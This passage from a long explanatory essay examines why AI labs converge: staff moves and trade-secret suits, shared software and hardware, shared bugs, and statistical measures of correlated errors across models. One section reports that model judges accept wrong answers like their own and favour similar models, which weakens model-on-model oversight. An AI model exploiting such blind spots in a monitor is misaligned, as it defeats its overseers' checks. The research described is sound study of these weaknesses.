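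The growth rates may matter more for convergence than the departures. Zeki put the annual growth of research and engineering staff at 152% for Anthropic, 97% for OpenAI and 27% for DeepMind. At those rates, at least 60% of these staff at Anthropic at the end of a year would have joined during it, compared with about half at OpenAI and about a fifth at DeepMind. Many newcomers come from universities or from companies outside AI, but a lab where most researchers arrived within the past year, with habits learned elsewhere, will find it hard to keep a distinctive way of working.

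### What a researcher takes along

According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), sought-after researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments, in addition to the knowledge in papers and code. Much of that judgment is about what doesn't work, since researchers remember the dropped ideas that their papers leave out.

A new hire's memory of failed experiments can save a lab many tests. Suppose a training run keeps becoming unstable, and exactly one of 20 plausible remedies works. A team that tests them in random order needs 10.5 tests on average. If a new colleague remembers that 15 of them failed at a previous job, the average falls to 3, and the colleague never has to reveal what the old lab finally did. An outsider could not detect this from the finished model.

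People also remember settings. If, as Amodei has remarked, some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, an engineer could take one to a new lab without copying a file. It is easy to remember a threshold for clipping extreme values, or when in a training run to start lowering the learning rate. But nobody can memorize a corpus of trillions of tokens, a library of reinforcement-learning environments, or the code that keeps tens of thousands of chips working together. If hiring makes labs more alike, the similarity should therefore appear first in methods and priorities, and much less in data.

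A lab that stops publishing to protect its methods may lose some of the researchers who know them. DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review in 2025 and a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the lab's hiring position worsened as the rules tightened, and Zeki's researchers think the rules weakened one of the lab's main attractions. The timing doesn't show that the rules were the cause, and the people Nolan interviewed also mentioned money, morale and rivals' shares.

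### Contracts and courts

Most American labs are in California, which has refused to enforce non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century, so an employer there can't stop a researcher from immediately joining a rival. Since 2024, the state has also treated non-compete clauses signed elsewhere as void.

English law gives employees less freedom to move. Courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it lasts no longer than the employer reasonably needs, and contracts often include long notice periods, during which the employee is paid but stays at home. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff. If better algorithms halve the necessary computation every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a researcher who waits six months arrives with methods that need 1.7 times as much computation as the latest ones, and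 after a year 2.8 times, though their judgment about what fails probably goes out of date more slowly.

California does protect trade secrets, and companies have begun to sue. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time, according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI rewrote its complaint, and Lin dismissed that too on 15 June, without allowing another amendment. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li, to reveal confidential information, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have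 done so. She reasoned that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to the summary in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

This leaves a lot of room for ordinary conversation. Apple's July 2026 suit against OpenAI may show where the limit is, although it concerns hardware. Apple alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former Apple vice president, used confidential codenames in recruiting and encouraged applicants to share secrets (Fortune, 2026). More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, according to Axios. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that hiring hundreds of a competitor's staff is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took confidential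 documents and OpenAI is using them.

### How researchers tested the link in semiconductors

Economists and management scholars studied the same question about chip engineers, and they had better records. A patent names its inventors and their employer, and it cites the earlier patents it builds on. If an engineer's name appears on a patent from one company and later on a patent from another, the engineer has moved. If the second company's patents then start to cite the first company's, knowledge has probably moved too.

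Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut used such records in a study published in *Management Science* in 1999. They looked at where the patents that cited important semiconductor patents came from. Chip companies cluster in a few places, so some local citation would occur by chance. To account for this, they compared the citing patents with control patents of similar technology and date. Knowledge stayed local only in some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley, and the movement of patent holders between companies helped explain the difference.

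In a 2003 study of when hiring works best as a way to learn, Jaeyong Song, Almeida and Geraldine Wu followed engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to build on the old employer's knowledge if it relied less on its own earlier technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and if the engineer worked outside its main business.

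If the same holds for AI labs, Shazeer's move may bring OpenAI less new knowledge than the headlines suggest, because OpenAI already knows a great deal about training large language models. Jumper may change Anthropic more, because his field is far from its core work. In that case, moves between the closest rivals would be as much a sign of the labs' existing similarity as a cause of it. A researcher can start work on a rival's pretraining team within a week partly because the job is nearly the same.

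Lawyers and examiners add some patent citations, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor knew the earlier work. Patent citations are still far better evidence than anything available for AI labs, which mostly keep their training methods secret and don't patent them.

### Techniques without a trail

No published dataset links a specific technique to a specific researcher's move. SignalFire and Zeki track where people work and roughly what they specialize in, but not what they did in each job. A proper test would need the date a lab began using a technique, evidence that it was not using the technique at some earlier date, and a record of who joined between the two dates. Closed labs release none of this information, and a lawsuit might not force them to. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the xAI case ended before the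 court had to consider how anyone could prove that OpenAI had used a stolen method.

Open labs offer a partial check on whether techniques spread when researchers change labs, and the few cases with known dates don't favor that explanation. Daya Guo, who co-wrote the paper that introduced GRPO, has since moved from DeepSeek to ByteDance. But ByteDance had published its own modified version of GRPO in March 2025, while he was still at DeepSeek.

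Keller Jordan, who invented the Muon optimizer, joined OpenAI around the end of 2024, soon after publishing it. OpenAI has not disclosed which optimizer it uses. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek did not hire him, but all three report training with Muon.

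## Shared software and hardware

A lab probably uses the same tools as its rivals, so it can come to resemble them even without hiring their staff or copying their papers. Training and running a model takes several layers of software, each relying on the one below it. Most of this software is free and public.

### From the chip to the chatbot

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is the software layer closest to the chip. Programmers use it to write kernels, small programs that thousands of units on a chip run at once. One Nvidia compiler translates a kernel into an intermediate language called PTX, and another, ptxas, turns the PTX into instructions for a particular chip.

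Most engineers use PyTorch or JAX to describe a network in Python as a series of operations on large arrays of numbers. The framework finds a kernel for each operation and computes the gradients, so these engineers never write a kernel. PyTorch normally runs operations one by one, while JAX passes whole calculations to a compiler called XLA, which can merge and rearrange the operations.

A frontier model is too large for one chip. Megatron-LM splits each large matrix across several chips. Each chip multiplies its own part, and the chips then exchange and combine the results.

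FlashAttention is a fast kernel for attention. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the full table of weights for one attention head has 17 billion entries, which take 32 GiB at two bytes each. Three such tables would exceed the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100. FlashAttention avoids storing the table by reading the keys and values in blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. For each query, it keeps a running sum of the exponentials of the scores and a running sum of the values weighted by those exponentials. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 in blocks of two, the first sum is e² + e¹ = 10.11 after one block and 11.11 after the next. Dividing the second sum by 11.11 gives the same answer as the ordinary method, apart from rounding.

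Reinforcement learning needs software that generates answers as well as software that trains the model. Libraries such as verl coordinate the two. A serving engine generates the answers, and after each update the library copies the new parameters to that engine.

The serving engines vLLM and SGLang also run finished models for users. vLLM splits the key-value cache into small blocks and assigns them as a conversation grows, so it doesn't have to reserve memory for the longest possible answer. SGLang lets requests that begin with the same text share the cache for that text.

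| Software | Developer | Labs with a documented link |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Nvidia | every lab that trains on Nvidia chips, including DeepSeek, Mistral and the Allen Institute |
| PyTorch | Meta | Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, the Allen Institute |
| JAX | Google | Google, xAI, probably Anthropic |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | Nvidia, Microsoft, Z.ai |
| FlashAttention | Stanford researchers | Mistral |
| verl | ByteDance | ByteDance |
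| vLLM | researchers at Berkeley | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral |
| SGLang | researchers at Berkeley and Stanford | xAI, Z.ai |

Some of these links are old or indirect. OpenAI announced its choice of PyTorch in January 2020 and may have replaced much of it since. DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that its serving engine had started as an early copy of vLLM but had since diverged from it. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, an article on security flaws in serving engines, lists xAI among the companies that have adopted SGLang. The evidence for Anthropic is a few code samples that use JAX, as Willison points out in *Anthropic*, a post about the company's 2025 service faults. Lockwood, who keeps notes on AI companies' systems, also thinks Anthropic uses JAX. But the samples come from serving code, so they don't show which framework Anthropic trains with.

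### Designs without fast code

An architecture without a fast kernel is expensive to try. Suppose a new design needs half the arithmetic of ordinary attention, but its code reaches only 15% of the chip's top speed, while FlashAttention reaches 60%. Each experiment takes twice as long, and a lab that compares designs by cost will drop the new one, even though code as efficient as FlashAttention would make it twice as fast as ordinary attention.

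Several hybrid models now use the delta rule to update their fixed-size memory. Researchers published the rule for language models in 2021, but each update depends on the memory left by the previous token, so a chip had to process text one token at a time, leaving most of its units idle. In 2024 an MIT-led group found an equivalent calculation that handles many tokens at once. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Next used Gated DeltaNet, which builds on the delta rule.

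MiniMax's M1 model of June 2025 combined full attention with linear attention, which needs less computation, but M2, released four months later, used full attention throughout. MiniMax (2025) explained that efficient attention could not yet definitively beat full attention in a real industrial system. LMSYS (2025), the research group that hosts SGLang, concluded from the case that a new attention method needs mature evaluation, data and infrastructure as well as a good algorithm. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* gives a different reason. At larger scale, MiniMax's linear and sliding-window variants became worse at connecting clues from different parts of a long document.

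MiniMax's next model suggests that weak reasoning, which better kernels would not have fixed, mattered more to the company than the state of the kernels. M3 returned to a method that needs less compute, but it used sparse attention, which still attends to individual tokens, instead of M1's linear attention.

Software also spreads settings, because many users leave a library's defaults alone. Frontier labs seem to do this less than one might expect. The weight decay of 0.1 that so many training reports share is ten times the default in PyTorch's AdamW, and DeepSeek's β₂ of 0.95 differs from the default of 0.999. Labs probably took these values from one another's papers. (GPT-3's paper had already used a weight decay of 0.1.)

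### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The losing ideas then look like failures, which may delay progress by years. Neural networks were once a losing idea, even though researchers knew the main method for training them by the 1980s. They took over image recognition only in 2012, when a network called AlexNet ran on two graphics chips.

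Hooker's more recent example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design that groups artificial neurons into small units. Researchers found these networks hard to test at scale because their calculations fit poorly with the operations that chips and libraries had made fast. Software can also favour one idea over another. For decades, the popular languages for AI research, such as LISP, suited programs that manipulated symbols and logical rules better than they suited neural networks.

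Graph networks are orders of magnitude slower to train than transformers on current chips. In a graph network, each item exchanges information only with the items it is connected to. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a transformer does the same with every token connected to every other. A graph with few connections needs less arithmetic, but the chips are fastest at multiplying large, full matrices and slow at fetching scattered items from memory.

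A design's early lead tends to grow. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how a design that trains efficiently attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, until its popularity looks theoretically inevitable. If this is right, independent discovery is weaker evidence of a design's merit than it seems, because two labs that arrive separately at the same design may only have found what runs well on the chips they both use.

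*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, measured how hard it is to move software to another chip. The study took about 65 functions each from PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow (an older Google framework), including the 20 most used, and ran each library's own tests on an Nvidia chip and a Google TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least some of their tests, as did 46% of the 20 most used. Some functions that worked were extremely slow, such as sorting a small array, which took 0.16 milliseconds on the Nvidia chip and 948 on the TPU. JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, passed about 97% of its tests on the TPU and ran faster there than on the Nvidia chip in most of them. The software versions date from 2022 and 2023, and short tests of single functions probably exaggerate the slowdown for a whole model, which a compiler can optimize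 better.

Beren (2023) disputes Hooker's picture in *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture*, an essay that he says overstates his view for effect. He thinks brains and deep learning use the same basic principles of intelligence, each adapted to its own hardware. On this view, neither the successful methods nor the chips are arbitrary. For example, any chip that separates memory from processors does most of its work moving parameters, since each parameter is used in only a multiplication and an addition. But Beren also writes that more brain-like hardware would support a parallel line of methods that researchers have explored much less. This nearly concedes Hooker's point, since it means the choice of chip decides which methods get attention.

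Another objection is that deep learning won on merit, since methods that improve with more computation tend to win and neural networks have improved enormously. Using similar hardware also lets ideas compete on more equal terms. In a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional society for chip designers, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind reply that such uniformity may hide better algorithms. They cite kD trees, which organize data so that the nearest match can be found quickly and which brought a speedup comparable to decades of progress in chips.

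Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges them to write algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet, partly to give manufacturers a reason to build it. DeepSeek's published request for a replacement for SwiGLU that takes less computation is a small example of this.

Hooker admits that the counterfactual is hard to test, since nobody knows how the neglected ideas would have done with equal support. Her argument explains well why labs on different continents all build networks out of large matrix multiplications, but it explains much less about how labs choose among such networks. For example, grouped-query and latent attention both run fast on Nvidia chips, and labs still disagree about which to use.

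### Errors that several projects shared

An error in common code acts as an accidental experiment, because it reaches many users who had no other connection with one another.

*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael Han, October 2024) described a bug in gradient accumulation. If a batch is too big for a chip's memory, the software processes it in parts and combines the gradients, which should give the same result as processing it all at once. But several libraries averaged the loss within each part and then averaged those averages. Suppose one part has 10 tokens with an average loss of 3, and another has 90 tokens with an average loss of 1. The correct average is (30 + 90) / 100 = 1.2, but the faulty method gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 because it counts each token in the short part nine times as much as each token in the long one.

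A researcher had noticed the problem in 2021, but the faulty calculation remained in use for three more years. The Hans say the faulty loss is always higher than the correct one, but their proof assumes that every part has the same total loss. If the short part in the example had the lower average, the faulty loss would be lower. The Hans worked with Hugging Face to correct its widely used training library, and other projects were also preparing fixes.

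The error disappears when all parts contain the same number of tokens. Developers usually pack pretraining text into sequences of equal length, so fine-tuning on conversations of different lengths is more at risk, although the Hans describe the error as universal, including in pretraining. They showed that it changed the loss and the trained parameters, but they didn't test whether it changed the models' answers or name any lab whose models it had affected.

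The unsafe messaging code that Oligo Security described in November 2025 affected only security. The engines' processes exchanged messages over network connections that didn't check the sender, and unpacked them with a Python function that can run code hidden inside a message. An attacker who could reach the connection might have taken over the server. Oligo found this flaw in Meta's Llama software in 2024 and later in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, a server from the company Modular, and a Microsoft research project. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) also attributes the flaw's spread to code reuse.

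The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed code from both. Meta, vLLM, Nvidia and Modular fixed their versions between October 2024 and June 2025, but Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete. Oligo also found thousands of connections of this kind open to the internet, some of which evidently belonged to working services. It reported no change in any model's answers.

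Faults may also exist much deeper in the stack. SemiAnalysis' *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* describes testing ptxas, the compiler beneath CUDA, on random programs. In three days, with help from AI coding tools, the author found 40 programs that ptxas translated incorrectly. A week later the total was about 80, though some of these failures probably share a cause. Almost every program for Nvidia chips passes through ptxas, so a fault there could in principle affect every lab that uses the chips, but random programs may contain instruction sequences that no real model uses.

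### Labs that use other chips

Google trains Gemini on its own TPU chips. A fault in Nvidia's ptxas assembler would not affect that training, but a fault in Google's XLA compiler might.

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's chips. MPT Solutions' *Renting Compute From Three Clouds Is the Default Now* quotes the company saying so, and Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* (2026) contrasts this variety with the practice of many of its peers. Trainium is a substantial part of the mix. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* forecast that the largest of Amazon's sites would hold just under a million Trainium2 chips.

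Anthropic ran the same model on three platforms, and its *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults from August and September of that year, two of which occurred only on TPUs.

From 25 August, a wrong setting on TPU servers sometimes gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who asked a question in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in the answer. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

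The other TPU fault was in the step that narrows Claude's choice of next token to the most probable candidates, which Anthropic did with a fast approximate search. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes went missing. XLA converts some 16-bit numbers to 32-bit by default to save time, so steps using different precisions could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a worse error that the workaround had masked, in which the approximate search returned completely wrong candidates for some batch sizes. The error affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which is slightly slower.

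A routing error unrelated to chip type sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The same parameters therefore gave visibly different answers on different hardware, which the messaging flaw never caused. Anthropic's benchmarks and safety tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company normally works to remove such differences, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes its "strict equivalence standards" for every platform. The article also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who wondered whether the flexibility of using several platforms was worth the slower development. If those standards work, the choice of chip should have little effect on Claude's behavior.

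DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, report that on 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its software packages, including kernels for latent attention and code for moving data between experts. They describe a trade in which Huawei gets a frontier lab to prove its chips, and DeepSeek gets computing power it can't buy elsewhere. They think DeepSeek will probably rely mainly on Huawei's software by 2027 or 2028.

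According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), Huawei's Ascend chips already handle substantial traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, most of them cached, and each user received about 138 tokens a second. The same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek can run the model on either company's hardware, but this doesn't show that it trained the model on Ascend.

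TPUs, Trainium and Ascend chips, like Nvidia's GPUs, devote much of their capacity to multiplying matrices (Huawei calls the units that do this cube cores). Because of this shared design, a graph network would probably run slowly on any of them, although a lab can escape a faulty compiler by changing suppliers.

### Code that models write

Models now do part of the work on the software that trains them. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* cites MiniMax's estimate that its system handles 30 to 50% of the daily work on reinforcement-learning runs, such as reading logs, fixing code and changing settings. In a separate experiment, MiniMax's M2.7 revised an internal programming tool over 100 rounds without human help, and the company's own test results improved by 30%. Raschka notes that the report gives too little detail to reproduce either figure.

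If models from several labs learned programming from the same public code, they may suggest the same fixes and settings to all of those labs. Oligo Security says that tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones, but it gives no figures. MiniMax didn't compare its model's choices with those of its engineers or other labs either, so the effect on variety is unmeasured. Models could also increase variety, because they make it easier to write a fast kernel for an unusual design. The person who ran the ptxas tests found this work much easier with newer models than with those from a few months earlier.

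### Dependencies and answers

A list of the companies that use a piece of software is most useful when the software breaks. Any company on SGLang's list had a reason to check its servers in November 2025, but the list doesn't include what each company uses SGLang for. Google Cloud is on it, perhaps because its customers run open models there, so we can't infer anything about Gemini from the listing.

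Models that share an inference engine can still give different answers, as when vLLM runs a Kimi model and a Mistral model with the same kernels.

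## How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers can't inspect a closed model's design, but they can give many models the same test and count how often two models miss the same question and how often they choose the same wrong answer. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so the counts mean little without an estimate of how often unrelated models would agree.

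### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree on being right or wrong 82% of the time. Two models with 50% accuracy would agree only half the time. Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

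k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If the two models with 90% accuracy agree 91% of the time, k = (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They disagree on 9% of the questions, half in each direction. Each model is therefore the only one to fail on 4.5% of the questions. Since it misses 10% in all, both fail together on 5.5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

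For Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, whose GPQA scores were nearly equal, error consistency would be 0 if their errors were independent and 0.95 if Qwen missed only questions that Gemma also missed. (It couldn't reach 1, because Gemma makes more errors.)

Error consistency counts any two wrong answers as agreement, even if one model chose B and the other chose D. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended it to a measure they call CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

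CAPA = (A_obs − A_exp) / (1 − A_exp)

A_obs = (1/N) Σₓ Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o)

A_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · (1/N) Σₓ 1/(nₓ − 1)

N is the number of questions, and question x has nₓ options. The inner sum runs over those options, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The values p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the correct option. The second half of A_exp is the chance that both models miss a question and pick the same wrong option, if each chooses at random among the wrong options.

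In the example above, with four options per question, A_exp = 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813. If the models always choose the same wrong answer on the 5.5% of questions that both miss, CAPA is 0.52. If they always choose different wrong answers, it is 0.22. Error consistency is 0.5 in both cases.

CAPA uses probabilities because comparing only models' top choices can mislead. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ although their predictions are nearly identical. When a model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can assign 1 to the answer it chose and 0 to the others.

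### Shared errors on multiple-choice tests

The largest comparison of errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler measure. It reports how often two models give the same wrong answer when both miss a question.

The first source was Helm, a Stanford leaderboard where 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The second source was a Hugging Face leaderboard where 349 open-weight models each answered 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options. There, the average pair agreed on 42.3% of shared errors, against a chance level of 12.7%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance.

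Even unrelated models can make the same mistakes more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If the three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of all errors, two unrelated models will agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, giving 1,800 ratings per model. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs by hand, subtracted their ratings from each model's, and calculated how strongly the differences correlated across models.

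They then ran a regression on each dataset to see which features of a pair went with more agreement:

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Pair of average accuracy from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | not available | not available |
| First model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.014 | +0.055 | +0.015 |
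| Second model one standard deviation more accurate | +0.013 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Additional effect if both are | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

The Hugging Face baseline of 0.398 also assumes different architectures, and accuracy on the résumé task means correlation with the human ratings.

On Helm, how often two models made the same mistakes depended much more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. When two models from different companies are both wrong, they should give the same wrong answer 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation below. A shared company adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added more (7.6 points) than high accuracy in both models (5.0 points). Whether a model used mixture-of-experts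 layers made no significant difference.

The architecture effect partly reflects models that share starting weights. Kim and colleagues identified each model's architecture by its class name, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM, and their list contains many models that individuals made by fine-tuning or merging Llama or Qwen models. Models derived from the same weights share pretraining data as well as a design. The same class can also include unrelated models. For example, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model uses the Llama class, but DeepSeek trained it separately. The figure of 0.076 therefore averages over related and unrelated models, and the effect of design alone could be much smaller.

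Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed connection. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and they both missed about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

To show the practical effect, they simulated a job market with 20 employers, each interviewing the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If the employers chose at random, only 0.75²⁰ = 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, so not every rejection was a shared mistake.

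Goel and colleagues divided 130 official models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. On both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models than among base models, and a preliminary check suggested that a different architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to reverse the trend.

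Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct on 71% of questions and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B correct on 67%. The Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on the multiple-choice version against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company.

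*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compares 12 models on common-sense questions in which an obvious detail distracts from what matters. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker models, including DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M2.7, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. These results may not contradict the link between accuracy and similarity, because the published matrix gives the share of questions that both models fail, without correcting for accuracy. A model that fails 5% of the questions can't share more than 5% with another model, while two models that each fail 60% must share at least 20%.

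### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

Even the corrected measures can indicate similarity between models that have nothing in common except the test. Suppose that every model answers the easiest 80% of the questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the rest, independently of the other models. Any two models will then each have 90% accuracy, and both will fail on 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of the questions. They will agree on 90% of the questions, which gives an error consistency of 0.44.

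Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with this in mind. (Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P = Φ(aᵢ θⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how strongly success on it depends on ability, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. To capture which wrong answer a model chose, the study treated every answer option as a separate item. Without the difficulty term, the models appeared highly correlated, much as in the earlier studies. Adding the term substantially reduced the excess correlation, which became slightly negative for some pairs.

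This is inconclusive because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the method will classify the affected questions as hard. When they analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked nearly independent. As they added other companies' models, the difficulty estimates changed and the OpenAI models turned out to resemble one another. Similarly, 40 random forests (a simple kind of prediction program) that predicted people's income from census data looked unrelated until the sample included other kinds of program.

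Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They could not tell from HELM whether its models are independent or so similar that the sample hides the similarity. On Hugging Face, they found two clusters of models that matched the models' origins, such as a shared contributor or model family, better than overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. They concluded that some real similarity exists there.

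The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants a second model to catch the first one's errors cares only whether both fail on the same 5% of questions, not why. Someone who wants to know whether similar recipes produce similar models needs to account for how hard the questions would be for any system. Nobody has a measure of that difficulty that doesn't depend on existing models or people.

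In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including recent closed ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. For each pair of models, they adjusted for how tempting the wrong answers were, which they estimated from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Shared wrong answers still exceeded chance by about 0.14 on average, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. However, they calculated the chance that both models fail from overall error rates, as error consistency does, so differences in question difficulty could still account for some of the excess.

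### Forecasts and estimates

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three models made similar errors on forecasting questions, which have no list of options to steer models toward the same error. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. The error on each question was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro compares these figures with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

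Some of the models' training data may have included the answers, since the questions closed between 2019 and 2025. Spiro marked a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with more than 95% confidence, which applied to 27.1% of the questions. On the remaining 414, the average correlation was 0.78, about the same as on the full set.

A more serious problem is that the same outcome enters both errors, which makes them correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two programs each independently picked a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, the outcome would have a variance of 1/4 and each forecast a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the programs' errors would be (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75. The three language models forecast far better than random programs would, with mean squared errors of 0.16 to 0.18, against 0.33 for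 random guesses and 0.08 for the Metaculus community. But the example shows that a correlation of 0.77 is not by itself evidence of shared reasoning, and the comparison with people is fair only if their errors came from similar questions and the same calculation. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove the problem.

Models also seem to share errors when they estimate quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. Errors in single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. The loss of information is large. The number of independent answers that n correlated answers are worth is

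n / (1 + (n − 1) r),

so thirty answers with r = 0.59 are worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty answers from a single model would be worth 1.1. Models overestimated or underestimated the same items beyond the general trend with the size of the quantity, and an audit that flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong did not change the result much. In contrast to the multiple-choice results, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

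### Answers to open-ended questions

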